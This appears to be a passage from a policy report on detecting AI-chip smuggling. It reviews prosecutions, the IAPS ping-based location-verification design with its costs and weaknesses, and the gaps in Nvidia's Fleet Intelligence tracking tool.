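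Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT company. Both have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. The complaint against Gong alleges that his associates obtained chips through straw purchasers, who buy in their own names for someone else. They allegedly claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that did not require a licence. The complaint also alleges that Gong's workers relabelled the chips in American warehouses and that the export papers described them as ordinary computer parts.

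On this account, the straw purchasers and the people directing them knew where the chips were going, but the companies that sold to them may not have. To those companies, each deal would have looked like a sale to an American customer, which needs no export licence and so leaves no licence file at BIS. A rule requiring the last known buyer to report the chips' location would have relied on the straw purchaser, whose role was to conceal the real customer.

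It is less clear that attestation data would have helped here than in the other two cases. The chips were supposedly for American customers and on paper never left the country, so a scheme that covered only exported chips would have missed them. Finding them would require registering chips sold within the United States as well. The straw purchaser would then have to name an American building, and no timely reply would come from it once the chips had left. But this would also bring every honest American data centre operator into the system, which would cost much more and probably meet more opposition.

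A reply from China would not have settled the matter either. The Justice Department announced the case on the day the government said it would allow H200 sales to China, and The Wire China points out that many of the smuggled chips were H200s. An H200 in Shenzhen may now be there legally, so BIS needs a registry that links each licence to particular chips to tell licensed chips from smuggled ones.

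A similar problem arose in Singapore in 2025, when prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers worth more than $390 million, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. The servers had gone to Malaysia. Fortune (2025) reported that the minister K. Shanmugam said the question was whether they had then gone somewhere else, "which we do not know for certain at this point". He had to ask Malaysia and the United States for help. If the servers had been running in Malaysia and responding to a landmark server there, he could have confirmed that from a day's data.

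### How many chips are missing

Prosecutors value the diverted goods in dollars, so chip counts for these cases are rough. Megaspeed's imports averaged about $34,000 per chip, including a share of the server around it. At that price, the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case contained about 15,000 chips, and the $160 million in the Texas case would have bought about 4,700.

That makes nearly 20,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because each newer chip counts as more than one H100 and some of the Texas chips never left the country. Even so, the minimum amounts in these two cases seem to make up less than a tenth of Epoch AI's total. If everything Company-1 bought had gone to China, the Super Micro case alone would come to about 74,000 chips, but prosecutors have not alleged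 that.

Megaspeed's 136,000 chips do not belong in this sum because they are imports, and nobody has shown how many of them left Malaysia. Some may also be in machines that appear in the Super Micro case, which prosecutors have linked to Megaspeed.

All of these estimates start with cases that somebody has noticed, so they reveal little about the rest. A registry with regular checks would make it possible to calculate an upper limit on the number of missing chips, which nobody can do today. If it listed a million exported chips and 950,000 had recently replied from the right place, at most 50,000 of the listed chips could be missing. Some of those would be broken or still in storage, so the true number would be lower.

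### How far to trust the sellers

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases are a poor guide to how often sellers lie, because prosecutors have no reason to write about resellers whose servers are where they said they would be. There may be thousands of such resellers. The cases do suggest that sellers' records are least reliable when chips have been diverted and the records matter most, because whoever knows about the diversion is often the one who sent the chips.

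Sellers' own checks still have some value. If the Super Micro allegations are true, the conspirators had to forge documents and prepare for audits because the compliance team asked questions, which took time and left evidence for prosecutors. Nvidia's visit to Megaspeed led to the refusal to open the boxes, which Nvidia would never have learned about from an invoice.

Huang has blamed diversion on leakage from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". He is right that a designer cannot follow a chip through three resales by asking each buyer. But that is a good reason to collect the data from the chip itself, which can identify itself to the designer however many companies have owned it. Some lawmakers have moved in this direction. A week after the first Super Micro indictment, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would have the Commerce Department demand more from chipmakers,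 according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

Sellers and deployers would still have to supply information that no chip contains, such as its buyer and intended building. They may lie about this too, but lying is riskier if someone will check. Company-1 could tell Super Micro that the servers were for its own use and back this up with a forged document. If it had also had to name a data centre and a switch-on date, it would have needed real chips there to respond by that date.

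## The designer-run system proposed by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

A chip can pass a check like that only if its designer has given it a key and firmware that can use the key. Later proposals mostly build on a design in a 2024 IAPS paper by Brass and Aarne. Brass and Aarne did not decide who should run the system, but named the designers and BIS as candidates. Avellar and Grunewald later proposed giving most of the work to the designers. An unsigned IAPS memo works out much of the engineering.

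### A check from start to finish

Before a chip is sold, its designer makes sure it holds its own secret key, then signs a certificate, a short digital statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip with a particular identity. Anyone with the designer's public key can confirm that the certificate is authentic. The IAPS memo proposes that designers issue the certificates during manufacturing and store them in a secure module on the chip. Brass and Aarne think the security modules already in Nvidia's and AMD's chips could probably do this after a firmware update.

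Once the chip is running in a data centre, it has to reach a landmark server. AI chips are built for calculation and mostly cannot manage a network connection, so the main processor (CPU) in the same machine opens an encrypted connection for them. The deployer controls the CPU and can run any software on it. Under the memo's proposal, the CPU may therefore only pass on messages that the AI chip has signed. If the CPU could sign for the chip, a quick reply would prove only that the CPU was near the landmark server.

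The landmark server then sends a fresh random number and starts its clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key, the CPU sends the signature back, and the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the certificate. The number has to be unpredictable, or the CPU could have the chip sign it in advance and send the signature back as soon as the number arrived.

Only the landmark needs an accurate clock. Brass and Aarne first describe a version in which the chip sends the current time, but that would mean trusting a clock in the deployer's building. They add that the landmark's own timekeeping could be enough, and the memo uses that approach.

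A single measurement is rarely enough because internet traffic varies. The memo suggests that each landmark within range take about 20 measurements in a row and keep the shortest time. Congestion and detours can only lengthen a trip, so the shortest time gives the best estimate of the distance.

Finally, the system converts the shortest time into a maximum distance and compares the result with the chip registry. The chip must be somewhere within that distance of the landmark, which forms a circle on a map. If the registered data centre is outside the circle, the chip is not there. If the circle includes the data centre but no part of China, the chip is not in China. If it includes both the data centre and part of China, the result is inconclusive and the landmark has to repeat the measurement. The memo proposes flagging a chip only after a suspicious pattern has lasted for hours or days.

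Researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. Transformer reports that their demonstration used Google Cloud Run, a service that rents out computing on demand, so a landmark server does not have to be special equipment or belong to the designer. The prototype shows that an H100 can take part in such an exchange, but it is much weaker evidence of how the method would perform with thousands of chips behind the firewalls of commercial data centres. Nvidia has since built software that also times replies to its own servers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

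Google may have gone further with its own hardware. Reuters, citing two people with direct knowledge of the company's operations, reported that Google tracks the location of its in-house AI chips and others in its data centres for security. But Google both designs and runs its in-house chips, so it doesn't have to persuade another company to cooperate.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal, the distance *d* between the chip and the landmark cannot be more than half of *t* multiplied by *v*:

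*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

The formula holds even if the outward and return trips take different times, *a* and *b*. Since *d* is at most *v* × *a* and also at most *v* × *b*, adding the two gives 2*d* ≤ *v* × (*a* + *b*).

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. If a chip takes 5 milliseconds to reply to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur, that time covers the trip both ways, so the chip is within about 500 km at fibre speed or 750 km at vacuum speed. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limits are 3,000 km and 4,500 km, so the chip could be in either city.

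To rule out Shenzhen, a reply must arrive within just under 25 milliseconds if signals travel at fibre speed, or about 17 at vacuum speed. To rule out all of China, the limits are about 19 milliseconds at fibre speed and 13 at vacuum speed, because the island of Hainan is only about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur.

A chip that passes this test may still have left Malaysia. The 500 km circle includes Singapore, which is about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur, and part of Indonesia. To rule out Singapore, the reply would have to arrive in under 3 milliseconds at fibre speed. Telling one Kuala Lumpur data centre from another would require measuring differences of a fraction of a millisecond, which ordinary network delays would obscure. The method is much better at showing that a chip is not in China than at showing that it is in the building named on its licence.

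#### Which speed to use

A limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum holds whatever equipment an adversary has. But it makes the circle 50% wider than fibre speed does, so the check can't clear as many correctly located chips. After some experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought that a check at vacuum speed might fail to clear a correctly located chip more than half the time. They use fibre speed in their examples and keep vacuum speed in reserve in case adversaries start using faster links.

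One of those examples shows that the choice of signal speed can decide whether a chip passes. A chip in Tokyo reports to a landmark in Osaka, with an average one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds. At 200 km per millisecond, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. At 300 km per millisecond, the limit grows to about 1,400 km and the circle includes parts of China, so the chip would fail even though it is in Tokyo. If the chip is in Shanghai instead, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the limit, at 200 km per millisecond, to 4,848 km. That result gives investigators a reason to ask about the chip but doesn't prove it is in China.

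Brass and Aarne assume for the exercise that Tokyo has no landmark server. A server there would easily clear the Tokyo chip at either speed, so adding a closer server is usually the simplest way to shrink a wide circle.

The other difficulty is that internet routes can be indirect. Data going from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km, may pass through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and cover 11,050 km. Brass and Aarne found that an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. At fibre speed, a round trip of 356 milliseconds limits the distance to 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so that reply time doesn't rule out any location.

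To deal with this, the landmarks in the memo's design also time one another. Their distances are known, so the operator can learn how delay relates to distance in each region and draw a curve that covers about 95% of the measurements. Studies using such methods have located computers to within about 100 km, with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. This is precise enough to tell most countries apart, but the studies did not test AI chips in Malaysia. A calibrated estimate also lacks the physical guarantee of the speed-of-light formula, because an unusually fast connection can have a shorter delay than the curve predicts for its distance. It would be sensible to use calibrated estimates to choose which chips to investigate and the speed-of-light formula to clear them.

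### How long the chip takes to sign

The time the landmark measures also includes the time the chip takes to sign. Each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the limit at fibre speed, or 150 km at vacuum speed. If the network took 5 milliseconds and signing took another 10, the limit for the Kuala Lumpur chip would be 1,500 km at fibre speed, which still rules out all of China. At vacuum speed it would be 2,250 km, which rules out Shenzhen but not Hainan.

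There seems to be no published measurement of how long an Nvidia chip takes to sign a challenge. The nearest figure is for the entire attestation procedure, which takes 30 to 60 seconds according to the *Confidential Compute Attestation Guide* of io.net, a cloud company. At fibre speed, a 30-second response would show only that the chip is within three million kilometres of the landmark, which suggests that timing today's attestation tools from start to finish would be useless for locating chips. Much of that time probably goes on steps the landmark need not time, such as checking Nvidia's servers for withdrawn certificates and approved firmware.

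If the operator knew the signing time, it could subtract it before calculating the distance:

*d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *s*) / 2

The value of *s* has to be the shortest time in which any genuine chip could sign, rather than the average. If chips took 10 milliseconds on average but some could sign in 6, subtracting 10 could place a fast chip up to 400 km closer than it was. The designer is best placed to know the minimum and can test it for every model and firmware version.

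It would be better to finish the slow work before the timed pings begin. In the memo's procedure, the landmark first authenticates the chip over an encrypted connection and then sends the pings. During authentication, the chip and the landmark could agree on a temporary secret that the CPU cannot read. The chip could then answer each ping with a brief calculation using the secret, which should take well under a millisecond and add less than 100 km to the limit. The answers would still depend on the chip's permanent key, because only the chip that had authenticated itself would hold the secret. Someone would have to write firmware for this, and the chip would have to accept it.

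### Why the designer can give a stronger guarantee

A reseller could build its own location check by fixing a tamper-resistant tracker to each server and timing the tracker's replies. Even excellent timings would show only where the tracker was. If someone removed the chips and left the rest of the server in Kuala Lumpur, the check would not detect the removal.

The designer can close that gap because it puts the key inside the chip, or certifies one that the chip has generated, before any distributor or smuggler handles the chip. A certificate issued later by someone else would depend on that party's belief that the chip was genuine.

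The chip designer also controls the firmware. The H100 checks its firmware at startup and includes signed measurements of it in its attestation, so an outsider can verify whether the chip is running an approved version. A deployer can change the software on its own CPU, but it cannot write new firmware for the chip and sign it as Nvidia. The designer can therefore make the chip answer timed challenges with the chip's own key and prevent other software from using that key. Existing attestation tools were not built for timed challenges. Intel offers a checking service that covers Nvidia chips. According to Intel's documentation, the evidence comes through Nvidia's driver on the same server as the chip. That is harmless when nobody is timing the reply, but a location check would have to keep the delay short and ensure the answer came from the chip.

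If researchers later find a flaw, the designer can issue corrected firmware. If a key leaks, the designer can withdraw the key's certificate so that landmarks stop accepting its replies. Replies to the landmarks may also reveal the leak. If landmarks in Kuala Lumpur and Frankfurt sent requests at about the same time and each received a reply from the same key within 5 milliseconds, there would have to be two copies of the key.

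Updates are a weaker remedy if the owner can reinstall the old firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100 appears to have protection against this, but that it is probably not secure enough, so new chips could be needed. A designer can fix the problem in its next model but can do little about the chips it has already sold.

#### What outsiders can check

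Once the designer has provided the key, the certificate and suitable firmware, other people can do much of the checking, so the designer does not have to run every part of the system.

| Part of the check | What only the designer can do | What others can do with its public certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Certify that a key belongs to a particular genuine chip | Confirm that a reply came from that key |
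| Firmware | Sign code that the chip will accept | Compare the chip's signed measurements with the approved version |
| Timing | Make the chip answer quickly with its own key | Run a landmark server, time the reply and calculate the distance |
| Leaks and flaws | Withdraw certificates and sign corrected firmware | Refuse replies from withdrawn keys and outdated firmware |

Companies other than Nvidia already do some of this work. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a Google tool that sends an Nvidia chip a random 32-byte challenge, collects the signed evidence and checks it on the customer's machine. Intel's service forwards the evidence to an Nvidia verification service, so Nvidia remains involved in each check. Google's approach would suit an independent landmark operator better, although the operator would still need Nvidia's current list of withdrawn certificates.

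According to NVIDIA's *Attestation* documentation, attestation also requires an H100 or later chip, a suitable driver and a confidential virtual machine, which is a protected software environment that shields a customer's work from the company running the server. This excludes the A100, an older export-controlled chip. A deployer that does not use confidential virtual machines would have to change its set-up, unless the designer wrote firmware that could answer location checks without one.

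The case for designer-built cryptography is therefore strong but limited. A valid signature shows an outsider that the designer's chip replied, provided the designer has been honest and has kept its signing keys safe. A designer that wanted to protect a large customer could be slow to withdraw a leaked key, and outsiders might never know. The signature also does not show that the landmark server kept accurate time or was where its operator said it was. Someone other than the designer can run the landmarks without weakening the chip's signature, and an independent laboratory could test the firmware.

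### What it would cost

The published cost estimates appear to conflict. According to IAPS's summary of the 2024 paper, setting up a system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald give a figure of up to $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. They credit these numbers to Brass and Aarne, but the server range matches a separate IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year.

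Brass and Aarne had a much smaller and cheaper network in mind. They thought several dozen landmarks at most would be enough to show that chips were outside restricted countries. They tentatively estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Forty servers would therefore cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years, including set-up. This fits their total, though the upper figure would leave only $100,000 for the firmware.

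The larger estimate has at least twice as many servers, and each one costs roughly four to twelve times as much a year. Extra servers improve accuracy by putting a landmark closer to more data centres. The higher cost per server may cover better security and more staff, which the servers probably need because their data would help people decide whether someone has broken the law. Other estimates of the network's size vary just as widely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* refers to "a dozen or more" landmarks, while AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500.

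The smaller budget is plausible for a first system that covers a few high-risk countries and is meant only to rule out that chips are in China. The larger one is a safer estimate for a permanent worldwide network. Even $12.5 million a year, spread over a million exported chips, is only $12.50 per chip, while Megaspeed's imports averaged about $34,000 per chip.

The checks should not strain the servers. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* whether such protocols could handle millions of chips. A million chips answering 20 pings a day would produce about 230 pings a second, shared among all the landmarks. Staff time is likely to be the bottleneck. If network trouble made one chip in a thousand look suspicious each week, staff would have to review 1,000 false alarms a week. The server estimates do not appear to include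 that work, or the time deployers would spend opening their firewalls and keeping the software running.

How long this would take is less certain. James Petrie, who has worked as a firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think the update would be much work for Nvidia. IAPS has suggested that a rollout could take as little as six months, according to Transformer, and Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those that could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates its feasibility as high but estimates two to four years. A quick start seems realistic for chips like the H100 that already have the necessary keys. Two to four years is more believable if the system has to withstand attacks by a government's engineers, because that may require hardware changes.

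### Where the method fails

The IAPS memo would require owners to report separately when they resell a chip or take it out of service, because a chip cannot reply while it is in transit, in storage or switched off. Smugglers forge this kind of paperwork, but the system would rely on it only while the chip is offline, and a registry could set a date by which the chip must reply again. Some legitimate data centres also keep their machines off the internet for security. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, and such sites might need inspections instead.

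A slow reply is easier to deal with. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume a chip is in a restricted country whenever a measurement cannot rule that out. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate but a poor basis for a penalty, since Brass and Aarne's experiments suggest that many chips that are where they should be would sometimes fail the test. The deployer should be able to test again, ask for a closer landmark or let an inspector in.

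An attacker cannot make a distant chip look close if the operator calculates distance using the vacuum speed of light. Brass and Aarne warn that a well-equipped adversary might defeat systems that use fibre speed or a calibrated curve, by sending signals faster than those systems allow for. Supporters sometimes leave out this exception, as Dorsey (2026) does in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* by writing that attackers can only add delay. More landmarks near the registered site would help, as would a stricter limit wherever the distance to a restricted country allows it.

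The landmark servers also need protection. Brass and Aarne report that an adversary who took over a third of them could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. Some methods can tolerate a number of false readings, and spreading the servers among several countries and hosting companies would make a takeover harder. Landmarks inside China would improve coverage, but they would be the least trustworthy because the Chinese authorities could access them.

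Attacks on the keys are more serious, because every other step assumes that only the registered chip can sign. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key, and they propose identifying chips by features of the hardware instead. A stolen key could make a missing chip appear to be in its registered data centre. But with a registry, each chip is expected to reply with its own key, so a smuggler hiding 200 chips would need 200 keys. If stealing a key takes a laboratory and days of skilled work, few smugglers will find this worthwhile. A software flaw that made keys easy to steal would be much worse, and the designer would have to repair it before anyone could rely on the affected chips again.

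How much these weaknesses matter depends on who is trying to cheat. Brass and Aarne distinguish companies that fear discovery and would spend little on cheating, companies that would spend a lot but still need to stay hidden, and governments or others that do not mind being caught. They expect even an imperfect system to deter most of the companies, and compare it to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. A determined government might defeat the checks, but it would have to fund the effort and keep the deception going.

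The smuggling cases mostly involve people who needed to stay hidden. They would struggle to keep faking signed and timed replies from hundreds of chips week after week. If they stopped replying and disappeared instead, BIS would at least know within weeks which chips to look for.

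## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: built by the designer, run by the deployer

More than 100,000 data-centre chips already report to Nvidia through Fleet Intelligence, the closest system in commercial use to the one IAPS proposed. Nvidia developed it mainly for maintenance. A company with thousands of AI chips can see on one dashboard which ones are overheating, failing or sitting idle. Because Nvidia built the tool for customers who wanted it, the customer controls nearly every part of it. That control makes sense for maintenance, but it is a serious weakness if the customer is a smuggler.

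### What runs on the customer's servers

The customer installs a small background program, or agent, on each server. Nvidia's *Inventory* guide says the customer then gets an access code from Nvidia's website and runs a command to enrol the server, which appears on the dashboard within about five minutes. Under the default settings in the *Configuration* guide, the agent sends health data every minute, updates the inventory every hour and runs attestation every 24 hours. Nvidia offers the service free and has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects. The agent can read data from the server but not change its settings.

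For each server, Nvidia's service records the chips' model and serial numbers, an internet address, a location, the last attestation result and whether the agent is online, according to Nvidia's *Get detailed node information*. Nvidia can see how busy the chips are, but says the agent collects only data about the machine and its state.

For attestation, the agent collects signed firmware measurements from the chip and sends them to an Nvidia service. That service checks the signature, compares the measurements with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that a particular genuine chip was switched on and connected that day. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide, attestation works this way on servers that are not in confidential-computing mode, so operators do not need the confidential virtual machines that Nvidia's other attestation tools require.

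Only Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation can do this. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and the older A100, but without attestation. For those chips, Nvidia has only the serial numbers that the agent sends. The deployer can rewrite the agent, which runs on the deployer's processor. A dishonest deployer could therefore probably make a server in Malaysia report the serial numbers of H100s that were in Shenzhen. Keeping the source code secret would make this harder, but the deployer would still control the machine.

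This is a large gap, because the smuggled chips in the Texas case were H100s and H200s. Nvidia may be able to close it, since the H100 has a secret key and researchers have already built a prototype in which an H100 replies to a landmark server.

### Where the location comes from

Nvidia's documentation shows two clues to a server's location, and the customer can influence both. One is the "compute zone", a label for a region or data centre that the customer supplies when enrolling the server. Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* guide says users can edit a zone's GPS coordinates.

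The other clue is the server's public internet address, which usually indicates the country. But the agent can send its data through a proxy, an intermediate computer that passes traffic on, and Nvidia might then see the proxy's address instead. If an operator gave a server in Shenzhen a proxy in Kuala Lumpur and a matching label, the server could appear to be in Malaysia. Many data centres use proxies for ordinary security reasons, so a proxy is not suspicious in itself.

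Timing the replies could expose this, and press reports suggest that Nvidia does so. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* says Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built a location check that could indicate which country a chip was in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool Nvidia now requires combines communication delay with other data from the server.

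Nvidia's technical documents do not explain how such a check works, and the release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.9 in its *Fleet Intelligence* documentation do not list one. Nvidia may be timing replies at its own servers and keeping the method secret to avoid helping smugglers. If so, outsiders cannot tell whether it times the chip's signed reply or only an ordinary reply from the host server's CPU, which would not show where the chip is.

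Even a well-designed check would give a fairly coarse location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that ping-based methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

### Who sees the data, and who can switch it off

The customer and Nvidia both have access to the data, but Nvidia has not announced any automatic feed to BIS. If BIS audits a customer, the customer can generate an inventory report and download it with Nvidia's digital signature. Nvidia says anyone can use the signature to confirm that its service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. A customer therefore can't secretly add 200 chips to the list before handing it over, so the report is much harder to forge than an invoice or a receiving report.

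The signature doesn't show that the location in the file is correct, since the customer may have supplied it. It also doesn't show that the list is complete, because the customer can filter the report by date, zone, group of servers or its own tags before generating it. An auditor should ask for an unfiltered report, preferably directly from Nvidia.

The customer can also switch the tool off. One setting disables attestation, and a single command in Nvidia's *Usage* guide unenrols a server, after which the agent sends Nvidia nothing. The customer can also stop the agent.

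Switching Fleet Intelligence off leaves traces. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* says that the inventory report gives the date each server enrolled and, if it has since left the inventory, the date it was removed. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says that the service keeps data for 365 days by default, though the customer can change this. If an operator enrolled 200 chips, ran them for a month and then sold them to a buyer in China, an auditor who checked within the year would probably see that they had gone. If nobody had ever enrolled the chips, the service would have no record of them.

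All this leaves the seven tasks only partly covered:

| Task | Who does it | What Nvidia has not assigned to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Vouching for the chip's key | Nvidia, for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips | Vouching for H100s, H200s and older chips within the tool |
| Recording the intended location | The cloud provider, by labelling its own servers | Matching those labels to export licences |
| Running the software beside the chip | The cloud provider | Checking that every server has it |
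| Operating the landmark servers | Nvidia, according to press reports | Letting outsiders test the timings |
| Judging results | Nvidia for attestation, and BIS if it carries out an audit | Reviewing locations between audits |
| Reporting problems | The cloud provider, if BIS asks | Telling BIS when a chip disappears |
| Paying and answering for failures | Nvidia pays for the service, and the provider for its own staff time | Answering for chips that never enrol |

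Holding the data may also increase Nvidia's legal exposure. If 200 enrolled chips stopped reporting on the same night, BIS could treat that as a red flag, whereas chips that never enrolled would leave no such record.

### From optional software to a requirement

When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it stressed that the service was optional and that customers would install it themselves. It also said that its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described the location feature as a possible deterrent to smuggling, but few smugglers would choose to install it. Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026, after trials with customers including the neoclouds Lambda and IREN.

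In the autumn, Nvidia began pressing cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Providers that didn't want partner status could apparently still decline. The announcement of 30 November covered all neoclouds outside the United States, whether or not they are partners.

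It is unclear how much of the overseas fleet the tool covers. Nvidia has said that the number of covered chips is growing, but it did not say in its announcement how many of the 100,000 are abroad or how many chips it has sold abroad in total. Some of the 100,000 are presumably in the United States, since Lambda is an American company. For comparison, Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000 chips, and Nvidia's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, runs hundreds of thousands. If there were a million Nvidia data-centre chips abroad and they included all 100,000 covered chips, the tool would cover 10%. The requirement should raise the share. However, the 100,000 also seem to include Hopper chips, which cannot use the tool's attestation.

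#### What happens to a neocloud that refuses

Nvidia has not said. Voltgrid News points out that the announcement also gave no start date or list of covered chips. Nvidia could put the requirement into its sales contracts, but a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and many neoclouds buy from a server builder or reseller instead of from Nvidia.

Nvidia's control over supply probably gives it more power over neoclouds than a contract would. Demand for its chips exceeds supply, so a neocloud that falls out of favour with Nvidia may not be able to grow. Relaying a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that Nvidia already uses this power to learn who neoclouds' customers are. A neocloud reportedly gets no chips until it has named its customers and told Nvidia how much computing capacity each one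 needs. If the data centre meant to house the chips falls behind schedule, Nvidia can reportedly take them back. Nvidia declined to comment. If it can demand customer lists from neoclouds, it should have little trouble getting them to install free software.

Nvidia can also reach some indirect buyers. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that in late November Nvidia told Dell, Super Micro and other server builders to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. But stopping sales to one buyer is harder than stopping all shipments to a country. Megaspeed, for example, kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia had cut it off.

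The threat of losing supply should work well on a neocloud that wants to buy the next generation of chips, but it will have little effect on a shell company set up for a single shipment, which never intended to order again.

BIS could make the requirement legally binding by making enrolment a condition of export licences. The neocloud would then risk its licence as well as its relationship with Nvidia. Rudometkin, the sales head at International Computer Concepts, might welcome that, since he has offered to adopt the tool. His complaints are about the November licence rules, which he told Martin were "another hurdle" and risked "vilifying an entire region". He said he did not yet know how much they would slow business, and he supported extra safeguards to weed out bad buyers.

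#### Buyers outside the requirement

The requirement covers neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia has not said that other buyers must enrol, whether they are US neoclouds, established cloud companies, banks, universities, telecoms companies or government laboratories. A reseller can supply any of these buyers without the tool.

This also makes it easy for smugglers to avoid the requirement by claiming to be a different kind of buyer. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use, so it might not have counted as a neocloud. The straw purchasers in the Texas case allegedly claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries that did not need a licence. Of the three cases, only Megaspeed clearly fits the description. Nvidia could avoid the problem by requiring enrolment for every chip sold for use in a high-risk country, whoever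 the buyer is. That would cover many honest companies, but they would only have to install a free program.

### Site visits and Huang's testimony

Nvidia still needs to visit sites, and it says it will continue its post-shipment checks to ensure that products remain where they are permitted to be. Fleet Intelligence could make these visits much more useful, because an inspector could arrive with a list of the chips that passed attestation that morning and ask to see the rest. Nvidia has not said how many visits it makes or how it chooses the sites.

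The company is also changing who oversees this work. On 17 November its board created a committee on national security and export controls. On 30 November Nvidia announced that a new chief compliance officer, not yet appointed at the time, will report to both Huang and the board. A new vice president for global intelligence will lead a team that assesses the security risks of products, services and customers. Having the compliance officer report directly to the board is the most useful of these changes, because the officer could raise doubts about a large customer even if Huang wanted to keep the sale. But Nvidia has not said who will review the Fleet Intelligence data, or what they must do if chips stop reporting.

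In his prepared statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. He added that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling", a problem he called too complex to solve unless industry and government work together. He promised to share information with the government.

He is right that Nvidia can't do everything itself. It cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia against the owner's wishes, prosecute a reseller or see every licence application. But several of the gaps in Fleet Intelligence are within its control. Nvidia could explain how it estimates location, try to extend attestation to Hopper chips and tell BIS when enrolled chips disappear. None of these steps requires a new law, although BIS would need staff to follow up the reports.

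### The thousand chips with Fleet Intelligence

Suppose the 1,000 chips for Malaysia are Blackwells and the cloud provider is a neocloud, so it has to use the tool. It enrols the 100 servers it has installed, and their 800 chips pass attestation every day. When BIS asks for a report, the provider downloads one that has a valid signature and correctly lists 800 chips in Malaysia.

The other 200 chips are not on the list because nobody has installed the agent on their 25 servers. The service records only enrolled servers, so the report doesn't show these chips as missing. BIS would notice the shortfall if it compared the report with its licence for 1,000 chips, but someone at BIS would first have to decide to audit this provider.

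If the reseller's buyer never installs the software, Nvidia receives no data from any of the 1,000 chips. That should be more suspicious, but Nvidia may not notice it either, because it may not know who the buyer is after several resales. Chips owned by a bank or an American neocloud could also send no data, because their owners don't have to enrol them.

The result would be worse if the chips were H100s. The provider could enrol its 100 real servers and then use altered software to report 25 more, with the serial numbers of the missing chips. The signed report would list all 1,000 chips and match the licence. With Blackwells, the fake entries would fail attestation unless the provider could relay the requests to the missing chips or had stolen their keys.

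Nvidia could identify the 200 missing Blackwells without new cryptography. It knows the serial numbers of the chips it sold. It could require each seller to report who bought them and where they were going, and give the final buyer 90 days from delivery to enrol them. After that deadline, it would have a list of the 200 chips that had never reported. Nvidia or BIS could then ask the provider for an explanation and send someone to check. Nvidia has not announced a plan to compare enrolments with its sales records.

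## Identifying chips without the designer's keys: two experiments

Nvidia could close most of the gaps in Fleet Intelligence, but it has not yet done so. An auditor who distrusts Nvidia, or who wants to check a hall of H100s that the tool cannot attest, needs other evidence. The auditor can visit the site or ask for a live video tour, although Avellar and Grunewald warn that a company could stage a tour or fake the video with AI. Remote checks also require a way to recognise each chip. Without the designer's keys, the main candidate is a hardware fingerprint.

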